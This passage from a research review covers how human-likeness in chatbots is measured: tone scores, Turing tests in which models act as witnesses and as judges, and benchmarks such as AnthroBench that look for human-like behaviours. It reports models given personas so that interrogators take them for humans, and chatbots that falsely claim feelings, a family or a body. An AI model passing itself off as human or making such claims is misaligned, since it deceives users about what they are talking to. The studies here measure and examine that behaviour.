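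Cheng and colleagues then compared the responses users preferred with the ones they rejected, using five datasets with hundreds of thousands of examples. The preferred responses had lower HumT on average, so users seemed to prefer less human-like outputs. But the difference was small. It was largest in PRISM, a collection of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, where the averages were 0.04 and 0.08. Because the score is a logarithm, this gap means the preferred responses were about 4% less human-like (e^0.04 ≈ 1.04). The paper's text gives 0.08 as the average for the preferred responses, but its conclusion requires their average to be the lower one. For greetings, the preferred responses scored 3% higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

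Users may also have chosen responses for their content. In one of the paper's examples, a programmer asks how to make some code asynchronous. The losing response has a more human tone, but it offers to help without answering the question, while the winning one lists ways to do it.

A more direct test gave weaker support. Cheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 500 pairs in which the preferred response had the lower HumT. On 500 new prompts where the training had clearly lowered the score, people preferred the new model's response 40% of the time and the original's 36%, a difference that was not statistically significant. So there is fair evidence that users don't generally want a more human tone, but only weak evidence that they want a less human one. Some of those who preferred the new model said they disliked an AI implying that it was sorry. They objected to the AI claiming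 a human feeling, which is a different problem from tone.

### True for a person, false for a machine

In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) studied which human claims a machine could truthfully make. Online workers rated 880 short exchanges from nine sources, imagining that the reply came from either a humanoid robot or "a friendly chatbot from the year 2027".

The raters thought a machine could truthfully say nearly everything in a set of restaurant and travel bookings, and about 90% of the replies in a set of empathetic conversations. But they rejected about a third of the replies from Blender, a chatbot of the time, and about half of the sentences in a popular set of personas, short descriptions that researchers give chatbots to make them sound like a particular person. Only about four raters judged each exchange for each type of machine, and many raters explained their ratings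 poorly, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The result for empathy suggests that a chatbot can be warm without pretending to be human, as in the warm reply to the bus message. The tired reply has the same problem as the mention of a sister in the pasta reply, because a judge that doesn't know who wrote the reply can't tell whether the claim is false.

Tone and self-reference also vary separately in real models. Ayad and Mitra had four models answer 690 questions about who was in the wrong in everyday disputes. GPT-4.1 Mini had the highest average HumT but used words such as "I" and "we" in only 12% of its responses, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest and used them in 84%. This is surprising, since "I" usually raises HumT. Counting these words gives only indirect evidence about human claims, because a chatbot can truthfully say "I can list three options" but not "I remember my first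 breakup".

### Passing without behaving like a person

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs of players communicate about tangrams, ambiguous figures made from simple shapes. In each of 50 rounds, one player described a figure and the other tried to pick it from a grid. When two people played, they soon settled on nicknames. Their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6, and their accuracy rose from 81% to 93%.

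GPT-5 played the same game with people who weren't told whether their partner was human. With the default prompt, 12% of its partners thought it was a person. The researchers then told it to use analogies such as "leaping dancer", keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. With these instructions, 59% thought it was a person, which is no different from guessing. When the partner was a real person, 84% thought so.

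GPT-5's messages were now about as short as a person's, but the mixed pairs still picked the right figure less often than pairs of people did, and reused fewer of each other's words. So the prompt changed how the messages looked and made GPT-5 much better at passing as human, but it didn't make GPT-5 coordinate with its partner as a person would. A judge that saw only a few messages might miss the difference.

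### Measuring a whole set of texts

Nieth and colleagues measured the human spread in five kinds of English text: spoken conversation, introductions to research papers, how-to articles, short stories and news. Seven open models wrote new texts from descriptions of the same situations. A program then counted 67 features in every text, such as past-tense verbs and nouns like "movement" that come from verbs. Finally, the researchers compared 600 model texts with 600 human ones using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

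MMD² = H + M − 2B

H is the average similarity between two human texts, M is the average similarity between two model texts, and B is the average similarity between a human text and a model text. If the two sets have the same spread, all three averages are equal and the result is 0. If a model instead writes one very typical text over and over, M is 1 because its texts are identical. With H at 0.5 and B at 0.6, the result is M + H − 2B = 1 + 0.5 − 1.2 = 0.3. The repeated text resembles human texts more than they resemble each other, but the result is above 0 because the model's texts don't vary.

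Two samples of human texts rarely differed by more than about 0.0025. Texts from all seven models differed from the human texts by more than that, in all five kinds of text. Giving the models up to three human examples helped in some cases but never closed the gap. The gap was much larger for spoken conversation than for how-to articles, and all the models sounded less personally involved in conversation than people did.

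No model was the most human-like in every kind of text. Qwen models came closest to people in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus 70B, a Swiss model, came closest in research papers and how-to articles. The models generally varied less than people, except in conversation, where they varied more. These were mid-sized open models such as Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3, so the strongest current models may do better. But any single human-likeness score would have a problem, because a model that writes news like a journalist may not chat like a person.

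### One impression, several properties

For *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups on human-like AI with 30 American technology workers. The groups met in October and November 2023, soon after chatbots had become common at work. Participants used "human-like" to mean many things. Some meant that a chatbot could keep up a back-and-forth conversation, or understand a question without the right keywords. Others meant fluent prose, and one mentioned comma errors that people often make. A product manager counted a self-driving Tesla as human-like because it could do a task that people normally do.

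The paper calls "humanlikeness" a suitcase word, meaning one that people pack several different ideas into. The workers also found this a practical problem, and one engineer asked how anyone could write guidelines for human-like AI without being able to define being human. Some variety was to be expected, because the moderators gave examples of human-like technology but deliberately offered no definition. The variety is still good evidence that people who build and use these systems don't share a definition.

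A large survey seems to point the other way. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who used chatbots for emotional support. The researchers expected to find three separate qualities: understanding the user's feelings, responding with emotion, and seeming human. They tested this with factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together across participants.

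The three qualities merged into one factor, which the researchers named "Humanlikeness". A question's loading shows how closely its answers follow the factor, with 1 as the maximum. "The chatbot shows emotional involvement when I share my problems" had a loading of 0.742, and "I sometimes feel like I'm talking to a person, not a program" had 0.667. The eleven questions the researchers kept for this factor had loadings between 0.586 and 0.742. Finding the chatbot "friendly and approachable" had a loading of only 0.453, too low for the researchers to keep it, so even these users didn't treat being friendly as quite the same as being human-like.

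The two studies are compatible because the focus groups explored what people mean by a word, while the survey measured which ratings go together. A user could form a single impression of a chatbot from its tone, its claims about feelings and how well it follows the conversation.

The survey also can't show that these properties go together in models, because it measured differences between users. In simplified form, a user's rating of a chatbot on one quality is

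rating = q + g + e

where q is how much of the quality the chatbot has, g is how generous the user is towards chatbots in general, and e is everything else. If a thousand people rate the same chatbot, q is the same for all of them and can't explain why some ratings are higher than others. But a generous user will tend to give high ratings on every question and a sceptical user low ones. This alone would produce a single factor, even if the chatbot were very warm and made no human claims at all. The real participants used different chatbots and had different conversations, so q did vary somewhat, but factor analysis of individual answers doesn't separate that from generosity.

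To test whether these properties go together in models, researchers would have to measure many models, average each model's scores over many users, and see whether models that score high on one property also score high on the others. Ayad and Mitra's results suggest that they may not, since the model with the highest HumT used the first person least. Four models are too few to establish a general pattern, but one exception is enough to show that one score can't be used in place of the other.

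A developer who tries to raise users' ratings of human-likeness might succeed because the chatbot follows conversations better, or because it has started to claim that it gets lonely. With a single overall score, both changes would look like the same improvement.

### Human-like behaviour and competence

The Tesla example introduces competence, which isn't on the list of five qualities. People often treat human-like behaviour as a sign of competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, warn that this can make researchers underrate language models. Anthropocentric bias means using people as the standard for abilities that a machine might have in a different form. It differs from anthropomorphic bias, which means seeing human qualities in a machine that lacks them.

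They identify two kinds. Auxiliary oversight means overlooking a cause of a model's poor performance other than lack of ability, such as an unclear instruction. The other kind is dismissing a model's way of solving a problem because it differs from the human way.

The tangram game offers a possible example of each. One change to the prompt made GPT-5's messages as short as people's, so its usual long descriptions didn't mean that it couldn't be brief. When two copies of GPT-5 played together with the default prompt, their accuracy rose from 56% to 99%, higher than that of any other kind of pair. Their descriptions were about 56 words long, mostly full of geometry, and hardly got shorter. A researcher who expected human nicknames could call this a failure to develop shared conventions, even though the copies reused their wording more consistently than people did.

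The models' success doesn't make them human-like, and it didn't carry over to human partners. With the same prompt, GPT-5 paired with a person was right only about 70% of the time by the end. Whether the long descriptions count as a fault depends on the question. A study of competence should count correct picks, while a study of human-likeness should compare the descriptions with people's. That comparison isn't anthropocentric bias, because people are the right standard for human-likeness. It becomes biased when a researcher uses it to judge competence.

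*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) raises a related concern about testing models on benchmarks meant for humans. These tests can be useful, but a high score doesn't show that the model reached its answers as a person would, and a low score may partly reflect a format that suits people better.

Some measures of human-likeness also measure competence. *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test for spoken conversation, has annotators rate responses on a long list of qualities, from 1 for strongly machine-like to 5 for strongly human-like. The scale reasonably treats natural use of "um" as human-like, but it also treats correct pronunciation and coherent reasoning as human-like, and mispronouncing a word or contradicting oneself as machine-like. These mistakes may have been useful signs of a machine among the speech systems of the time,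 but people make them every day, so a judge that followed the scale literally would mark down real people for them.

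## Can a model judge tell people from machines?

Whether a person or a machine wrote a reply is a matter of fact, unlike whether the reply has a human tone. A researcher can therefore hide who wrote it from a model judge, ask the judge to guess, and count its mistakes. Turing tests provide suitable conversations and a record of what people guessed.

### The Turing test and its inverted form

Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as a practical substitute for asking whether machines can think. In the three-party version, a human interrogator exchanges text messages with two witnesses at the same time, one a person and the other a machine. Both try to convince the interrogator that they are human, and the interrogator then picks which one is. The machine passes if interrogators pick it at least half the time, because this means they can't reliably identify the human.

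In the two-party version, the interrogator talks to a single witness and decides whether it is human. This is easier for the machine because an interrogator who trusts everyone will pass every machine, whereas an interrogator with two witnesses has to reject one.

An inverted Turing test puts a machine in the judge's place. Stuart Watt proposed it in *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test* (1996). He argued that people have a "naive psychology", an evolved faculty for predicting how others will behave, and that they rely on it when they decide whether a machine has a mind. He designed the inverted test to examine these decisions directly, so a machine passes if it makes the same judgements as people, even when they mistake a machine for a person. Recent studies mostly score judges on accuracy instead, and a judge can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

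### How GPT-4.5 beat real people

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports on 1,023 games with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each game lasted up to five minutes, with a median of eight messages. Some models got only a basic prompt, with some background on the game and recent news and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also got a persona, including instructions on writing style. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that the interrogators could spot an obvious machine.

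The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

| Machine witness | Without a persona | With a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | not tested |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person, 69% of the time among undergraduates and 76% among online workers. Longer conversations didn't change the results much. In a second experiment with 15-minute games, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%.

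A machine can beat people at seeming human because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and chatbots behave. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Interrogators' most common reasons concerned writing style (27%) and conversational flow (23%), and they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. The human witnesses had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have matched GPT-4.5 if asked to play the same character.

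The models did much worse without a persona, even though the basic prompt told them they were in a Turing test. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out how to do so. This matters for judging too, because a judge has to know how people behave differently from machines.

### GPT-4 and GPT-4o as judges

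The first results for model judges were poor. In 2024, Rathi, Taylor, Bergen and Jones gave GPT-4 transcripts of 500 two-party games and asked whether each witness was human. GPT-4 was right 36.4% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the live interrogators. It called real people human 34.8% of the time and the best GPT-4 witness human 70.9% of the time.

People who read the transcripts also called the best GPT-4 witness human more often than they did real people, so a judge's preference for model-written text may not explain the mistake. Their accuracy was 16 points below that of the live interrogators. As a judge, GPT-4 did better when it saw many transcripts in series than when it saw each one alone, perhaps because it could compare the witnesses.

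The readers and the live interrogators came from different populations, which might explain the gap between them. Rathi, Bergen and Jones (*Judging the Judges: Displacing and Inverting the Turing Test*, 2025) therefore repeated the experiment with students from a single population. One group played 616 two-party games, a second group of 50 read the transcripts, and GPT-4o judged the same transcripts.

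| Judge | Right about people | Right about machines | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live interrogators | 71% | 60% | 64% |
| Readers | 73% | 53% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 25% | 49% |

This time the readers did about as well as the interrogators, so asking the questions oneself may not be much of an advantage.

The 49% in the last column makes GPT-4o look like a worse judge than it was, because the witness was a machine in 395 of the 616 games and GPT-4o called 81% of the witnesses human. A judge that always answered "machine" would have been right 64% of the time, as often as the live interrogators. When people and machines are given equal weight, the average accuracy is 65.5% for the interrogators, 63% for the readers and 58.5% for GPT-4o, which is still the lowest of the three.

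GPT-4o also did badly by Watt's standard. Its verdicts agreed with the live interrogators' at a kappa of 0.20 and with the readers' consensus at 0.27, whereas the readers agreed with one another at 0.54. GPT-4o was much more likely than people to cite politeness and perfect grammar as signs of a machine, and an informal tone or humour as signs of a person. A prompt can change all of these traits. When GPT-4o played a witness with an informal style, the GPT-4o judge called it human 95% of the time and the readers 84%. Both called real people human less often than that.

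### Newer judges that see both witnesses

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) used pairwise judging, so a judge gains nothing by guessing "machine" or "human" every time. It used 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. In each pair, the same interrogator talks to a person in one transcript and a machine in the other, and the judge has to say which witness is the person. The table shows each judge's best result among the reasoning settings tested.

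| Judge | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPTZero | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.2% |
| Live interrogators | 54.6% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.0% |

The best model judges were over 20 points more accurate than the people who had held the conversations, while GPT-4's accuracy was close to chance. GPTZero is a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, such as the probability a language model assigns to each word. The table gives its result on the witness's messages alone, but it still did reasonably well when the interrogator's messages were included (86.2%).

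Reasoning helped less here than on questions with a calculable answer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.6% without reasoning and 77.9% with maximum reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 63.2% to 58.4%. Using a newer model helped more. Claude Opus 4.1 had scored only 60.1%, so judges released since Opus 4.6 may well outscore it. Anyone can submit a judge's verdicts to the benchmark's public leaderboard.

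The human interrogators had the advantage of asking whatever they liked, while the model judges could only read the transcripts. But the judges may have had advantages too. The best ones came out after GPT-4.5 and the other witness models, and may have learned from those models' outputs during training. Some may also have already seen the transcripts, which Jones and Bergen had published.

A judge may not need much understanding of people to do well on this test. Hager and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on transcripts labelled with the right answer. It then identified the human in 78.5% of pairs it hadn't seen, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6. A simpler classifier that used only word frequencies got 47.0%, so the useful patterns must go beyond individual words.

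People aren't much better at judging other kinds of text. In *TURING*, by Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 214 people tried to tell human-written texts from model-written ones in ten genres and were correct about 59% of the time.

### Witnesses with a persona

In 271 of the 557 pairs, the machine witness had a persona. The next table shows how often each judge mistook the machine for the human.

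| Judge | Without a persona | With a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Live interrogators | 31% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 41% |

Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.8% when the witness had no persona to 59.0% when it had one, and GPT-5.5's fell from 93.4% to 57.6%. Both models still did better than guessing, while the interrogators did clearly worse.

The columns don't cover exactly the same models, because GPT-4o and ELIZA never had a persona and appear only in the first. This can't explain the fall, though, because Claude Opus 4.6 made only 12 mistakes in the 286 pairs without a persona. Even if all 12 were on the 145 pairs with GPT-4.5 or Llama, it would have been right on 92% of those.

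GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed when the witness had a persona. A persona can change what a witness says about itself and how casually it writes without removing the patterns that GPTZero detects. GPTZero was right in only 59% of the 61 ELIZA pairs, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were right in all of them. Without those pairs, GPTZero's accuracy was about 93%. ELIZA's replies look mechanical to almost any reader, but they lack the statistical patterns of a modern language model's text. GPTZero and the language models therefore fail on different witnesses.

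This persona was only one character, tried on two models. The interrogators also knew that one witness was a machine, and they often asked questions designed to expose it. Ordinary conversations contain fewer such questions, so they may give a model judge less evidence.

### Judging speech

People still did better than the general-purpose model judges in a test of spoken conversation. *Human or Machine?* collected recordings of people talking to each other and to nine speech systems, and added conversations made entirely with synthetic voices. Listeners heard one conversation at a time and decided whether the second speaker was a person. No system passed, and listeners took the systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time.

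Nine general-purpose models then judged a test set of 430 recordings. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 62.8% of the time, and the average across the nine was 45.3%. People were right 72.8% of the time. About two thirds of the recordings had a machine speaker, so a judge that always answered "machine" would have scored 67%, more than any of the nine models.

The models also erred in opposite directions. GPT-4o's audio version recognised 96% of the human conversations but detected only 27% of the speech systems and 1% of the synthetic conversations. SeaLLMs-Audio, a smaller open model, recognised only 11% of the human conversations but detected 85% of the speech systems. A developer could therefore make the same speech system look much more or less human by choosing between these judges.

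This doesn't necessarily conflict with the text results. The speech judges were older models than Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and they had to interpret sound. They also judged one conversation at a time, so a tendency to answer "human" could lower their accuracy far more.

Training made a large difference. The researchers trained an open model, Qwen2.5-Omni, to predict people's ratings of 18 qualities, such as rhythm and emotional expression, and to combine those ratings into a verdict. This judge was right on 96% of the recordings, 23 percentage points more than people. The same model trained in a more standard way, without the 18 ratings, was right on only 57%. The trained judge also did well on recordings from three other collections, so it hadn't simply memorised the voices in its training data.

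### A good detector can be a poor measure of passing

Whether a chatbot passes a Turing test depends on whether people believe it is human. A model that correctly identifies the chatbot as a machine doesn't measure that belief, so these accuracy figures don't show that even the best model judges can replace people in the test.

A detector that always identified the human in *Inverse Turing Bench* would still predict poorly which participant seemed human to the interrogators. It would agree with them only when they were right, which was 54.6% of the time across all pairs and 39.9% of the time on pairs with a persona. The second figure is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

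The same problem affects real judges to a lesser degree. If a judge's accuracy is a and people's accuracy on the same pairs is h, then

highest possible agreement = 1 − |a − h|

GPTZero can agree with the interrogators on at most about 65% of the pairs, because its accuracy is 0.894 and theirs is 0.546. The limit for Claude Opus 4.6 is 77%. Either one's actual agreement with the interrogators could be much lower, because even two judges with the same accuracy can make their mistakes on different pairs.

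The same kind of witness can therefore get very different scores for human-likeness depending on the judge. The score is how often a judge picks the machine over a real person, and 50% means the judge can't tell them apart. Witnesses with a persona score 60% when people judge, so their perceived human-likeness is higher than that of the real people they played against. With GPTZero they score around 7%, since its accuracy on language models is about 93% and the persona made little difference. Their messages must differ from human messages in ways a detector can find almost every time, so their actual human-likeness is low.

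The first score matters to researchers studying how easily chatbots could deceive strangers online, while the second matters to those who want to replace human participants with chatbots in a psychology experiment. The chatbots' replies could differ from human replies in ways that affect the results, even if no reader would notice.

The second score is also harder to determine than the first. GPTZero picked ELIZA over the human in 41% of pairs, which would make ELIZA far more human-like than GPT-4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 never picked ELIZA, so the true figure must be close to zero. When a detector fails, it shows only that this detector can't find a difference. Researchers would have to use the best judge available for each witness, and the score could fall when a better judge came out, even though the chatbot hadn't changed.

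A detector can be highly accurate even when the difference between human and machine text is small. If a chatbot wrote exactly like a person except that it never used semicolons, a detector with enough text could catch it nearly every time. Statistics that compare whole sets of texts, such as the one Nieth and colleagues used, are better measures of how much human and machine text differ.

A team humanizing a chatbot could draw opposite conclusions from the two scores. Adding a persona doubled the share of interrogators who took GPT-4.5 for the human, from 36% to 73%. A team that relied on GPTZero would have seen little progress and might have dropped the persona. Claude Opus 4.6 would have been more useful, because its error rate also rose, from 4% to 41%. It might rank two versions of a chatbot in the same order as people would, even though it underestimates how convincing both are. Results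 from one persona and two models are only weak evidence for this.

A better approach would be to ask the judge which witness most interrogators would pick as the human, and compare its answers with people's verdicts. Each of Jones and Bergen's games has only one interrogator's verdict, which may be partly luck, so several people should read each transcript. The judge should lose points for catching a machine that fooled most of these readers, as Watt proposed.

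In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into anonymous live group chats, four to a room. After three minutes, each participant, human or model, had to say which of the others were human. The people mistook some of the models for humans. Because everyone in a room judges the same conversation, researchers can check whether the models suspect the same participants as the people do. A model judge can also ask its own questions.

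## Judging human-like behaviours and characters

A judge can also check a text for one behaviour at a time instead of guessing who wrote it. For example, a researcher can ask whether the writer of the chatty pasta reply claims to have a family, and the judge only has to find the mention of a sister. This takes less interpretation than rating how human the reply is on a scale from 1 to 5, where the judge has to decide how much "so yeah" should count.

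Judges seem to match people better on narrow questions. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) compared a model judge with the average of five human raters on a small sample of 36 chatbot replies. The judge came closer to the raters on harm and emotional language than on general human-likeness, which the paper describes as more subjective. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) gave GPT-5-mini and human annotators the same written definitions of how a chatbot could break its assigned role. On clear breaches, the judge agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other (90.7% and 91.0%), though these figures aren't corrected for chance.

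### AnthroBench, step by step

The best-known test of this kind is AnthroBench, which Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*. It covers 14 behaviours that could lead users to see a chatbot as a person.

| Category | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Personhood | sentience, personal history, personal relationships, saying "I" or "we" |
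| Internal states | desires, emotions, agency |
| Physical embodiment | having a body, moving, sensing |
| Relationship-building | empathy, validation, relatability, mentioning a friendship or romance with the user |

The test works as follows:

1. The researchers wrote 120 opening questions, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" A model adapted each one to eight situations, including planning a trip and coping with burnout, to make 960 opening messages.
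2. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user. It sent each opening message to the chatbot and continued the conversation for five turns, so each chatbot produced 4,800 replies.
3. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash judged every reply. They answered a separate yes-or-no question about each behaviour, three times over. An ordinary program counted the pronouns.
4. Each judge's most frequent answer became its vote, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two of the three judges voted for it.

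There were 561,600 answers for each chatbot. The judge prompt defined the behaviour and gave examples of replies that did not show it. In pilot tests, adding examples that did show it had led to more false alarms.

The four chatbots, all from 2024, behaved similarly. They often said "I" and built relationships with the user, mostly by affirming the user's feelings and opinions. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply. This supports testing longer conversations, but it doesn't show that chatbots become more human-like as a conversation goes on. If a behaviour had a constant 10% chance of appearing in each of five replies, about 76% of its first appearances would still come after the first reply.

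To check the judges, 37 people labelled 924 of the exchanges, with three people labelling each one. The judges generally agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. But people agreed far more on some behaviours than on others. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was 0.62 for personal history and only 0.11 for empathy. Even a narrow question can therefore be vague. One rater may count "That sounds exhausting!" as empathy, while another considers it a stock phrase.

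### Do these behaviours make a chatbot seem human?

Ibrahim and colleagues then tested whether the behaviours affect how people see a chatbot. They wrote two opposite prompts for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one, they told the model that it was sentient, had a body and a past, and could make friends. In the other, they ruled out all of this, along with empathy and the word "I". They randomly assigned 1,101 people to one of the two versions. Each person talked with the chatbot for 10 to 20 minutes, knowing that it was an AI, and then rated it on four five-point scales, such as machine-like to human-like.

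The average rating was 4.00 for the first version and 3.25 for the second. Participants also described the chatbot in a short paragraph, and those who had used the first version were more likely to write about it as if it were a person.

This is good evidence that the behaviours make a chatbot seem more human when they occur together. It doesn't show which of them matter, because the prompts changed all of them at once. A chatbot that can't say "I" or sympathise may also sound unusually stilted, which could explain part of the gap. Because the experiment compared two extremes, it also doesn't show whether users would notice a small difference between the AnthroBench scores of two ordinary chatbots.

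*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) records when a chatbot maintains a boundary with the user, which AnthroBench doesn't. It has 368 prompts based on 31 behaviours related to companionship, and it labels each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or neutral. Reinforcing replies were much more common in all the models tested, which included Claude 4 and o3-mini.

The original test used a single judge. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) used three, which rated the relevance of each of ten behaviours to a reply as low, medium or high. All three gave different ratings in about 1.6% of cases, compared with the 22% expected if they had picked ratings at random. The 1.6% doesn't include cases where one judge disagreed with the other two.

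### Why 95% accuracy says so little

*Examining Human-Like Behaviors in LLMs* (Kim, Bowler and Gatys, 2026) tested GPT-4o, which AnthroBench had also covered, and three newer chatbots: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5-mini played users with seven aims, from asking for advice to flirting, and five profiles, such as a lonely user or one who trusts AI too much. This produced 21,000 conversations of five turns each. A panel of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 labelled every reply for 14 behaviours by majority vote.

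The list differs from AnthroBench's. It has three kinds of claim to human qualities (inner states, personhood and a body), six ways of building a relationship, and five ways of maintaining a boundary, such as refusing a request or denying feelings. A total score would make little sense, because both "I'm an AI, so you can't hurt my feelings" and "I grew up in Shanghai" would raise it.

To check the panel, people labelled 1,077 replies. On average, each judge's accuracy was above 95%, but Kim and colleagues considered this figure uninformative because most of the behaviours are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies claim a human past, and three judges look for them:

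| Judge | Claims found | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "absent" | 0 of 20 | 0 | 98.0% | undefined | 0% | 0% |
| Careless | 10 of 20 | 15 | 97.5% | 40% | 50% | 44% |
| Careful | 18 of 20 | 2 | 99.6% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Precision is the share of the judge's "present" labels that are right. Recall is the share of the real cases that the judge finds. F1 combines them:

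F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, and it is 0 if the judge finds nothing. The judge that always answers "absent" is useless, but it has a higher accuracy than the careless judge, which finds half of the claims.

The panel's mean F1 was 80.4%, compared with 75.9% for GPT-5.2, the best single judge. The panel's F1 varied a lot between behaviours. The last column below gives the ratio of the number of replies in which the panel reported a behaviour to the number in which people did. This ratio equals recall divided by precision.

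| Behaviour | Precision | Recall | F1 | Panel's count ÷ people's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | 100.0% | 95.2% | 97.6% | 0.95 |
| Admitting limits as an AI | 93.7% | 93.0% | 93.3% | 0.99 |
| Claiming inner states | 75.6% | 92.2% | 83.1% | 1.22 |
| Empathy | 70.7% | 93.9% | 80.7% | 1.33 |
| Relatability | 66.7% | 72.7% | 69.6% | 1.09 |
| Claiming to be a person | 91.7% | 55.0% | 68.8% | 0.60 |
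| Remembering the user | 37.5% | 60.0% | 46.2% | 1.60 |

The panel was very good at recognising refusals but reported a third more empathy than people did. It missed 45% of the claims to be a person, which would include a chatbot mentioning its sister. A developer who relied on the panel could therefore think such claims were much rarer than they are.

The figures for memory probably come from very few examples. They are consistent with a panel finding six of ten real cases and raising ten false alarms, so a larger sample could change them a lot. The behaviour is also hard to define. In one role-play, the user plays Hermione from the Harry Potter books, and the chatbot recalls "that time we saved Buckbeak". The researchers count this as memory, but another reader might say that only the character is remembering.

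The human labels were inconsistent too, with an alpha of 0.23 among the people compared with 0.71 among the three judges. The researchers took the majority of three human labels and corrected some of them, which should have removed part of the noise. But they don't report how well one person's labels would match the final ones, so we can't tell how close an F1 of 80% is to the best achievable score.

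Kim and colleagues also asked the broad question of how human the chatbot sounded, in 175 conversations. People gave it an average of 3.41 out of 5, and GPT-5.2 gave it 3.73. Yet GPT-5.2 flagged an average of 0.75 replies per conversation as unnatural, while people flagged 0.29. This makes it hard to say what GPT-5.2's human-likeness score was measuring.

### Three judges from one company

OpenAI made all three judges on the panel and two of the four chatbots they judged. A preference for related models may matter less here than in pairwise judging, where the judge picks a winner, but it could still affect which phrases the judges flag. For example, a GPT judge might treat "I'm happy to help" as a set phrase if it is common in GPT models' replies, but count a less familiar phrase from Claude as a claim to have feelings.

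The human labels can't rule this out, because at least 875 of the 1,077 labelled replies came from GPT-4.1 mini. They show that the panel's labels for that chatbot were mostly reasonable and that the panel wasn't, for example, inventing refusals. They also support the finding that GPT-4.1 mini showed more empathy towards lonely users. But they can't show whether the panel applied the same standard to Claude and Gemini.

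This matters because one of the study's main findings is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the most human claims, built the most relationships and maintained the most boundaries. If Claude and GPT-4.1 mini both claim inner states in 10% of their replies, but the panel overcounts by a factor of 1.22 for GPT-4.1 mini, as it did in the labelled replies, and 1.6 for Claude, the measured rates will be about 12% for GPT-4.1 mini and 16% for Claude. The 1.6 is invented, but the human labels don't rule it out. Claude's lead may well be real, and a few hundred labelled replies from each chatbot would settle whether it is.

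A judge's errors can depend on which model it is judging. In a small pilot for *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), the judge rated Claude's ornate, empathic style higher than five human annotators did, but rated a Gemma model slightly lower than they did on human-likeness. The annotators could see the judge's scores while rating, which probably pulled their ratings towards the judge's, so the real differences may be larger.

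The three judges' high agreement with each other is weak evidence that they were right, because models from one family tend to share mistakes.

### What people accept from a chatbot

A developer who finds a behaviour still has to decide whether to remove it. Kim and colleagues therefore asked their human raters how appropriate each behaviour was in a chatbot's reply, and how appropriate it would be if a person had written the same words.

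Raters found refusals, admissions of limits and other boundary-setting more appropriate from a chatbot than from a person. The reverse was true of claims to human qualities and of relationship-building. The gap was largest for claims about inner states, personhood or a body, and for expressions of friendship or romance towards the user. Replies with these behaviours also got lower ratings for helpfulness and for their likely effect on the user.

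But raters didn't object to warmth in general. They gave empathy from the chatbot the top rating 72% of the time, and agreement with the user 75% of the time. One rater objected to "I'm here for you!" because it could make a user emotionally dependent, and suggested "I'm here to help" instead.

Chatbots' human-like claims got lower ratings in role-play and romance than in advice and small talk. This is surprising, since a user who starts a role-play has invited the chatbot to pretend. One possible reason is that the claims were milder in advice, where a chatbot might say it prefers one option, than in a love scene, where it might describe its body.

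The raters all worked for one American technology company. They rated the chatbot and the imagined person one after the other, which may have exaggerated the contrast. But the results suggest that "more human-like" is a poor goal for a chatbot, because people seem to welcome some human-like behaviours and dislike others.

### Can a judge tell who is speaking?

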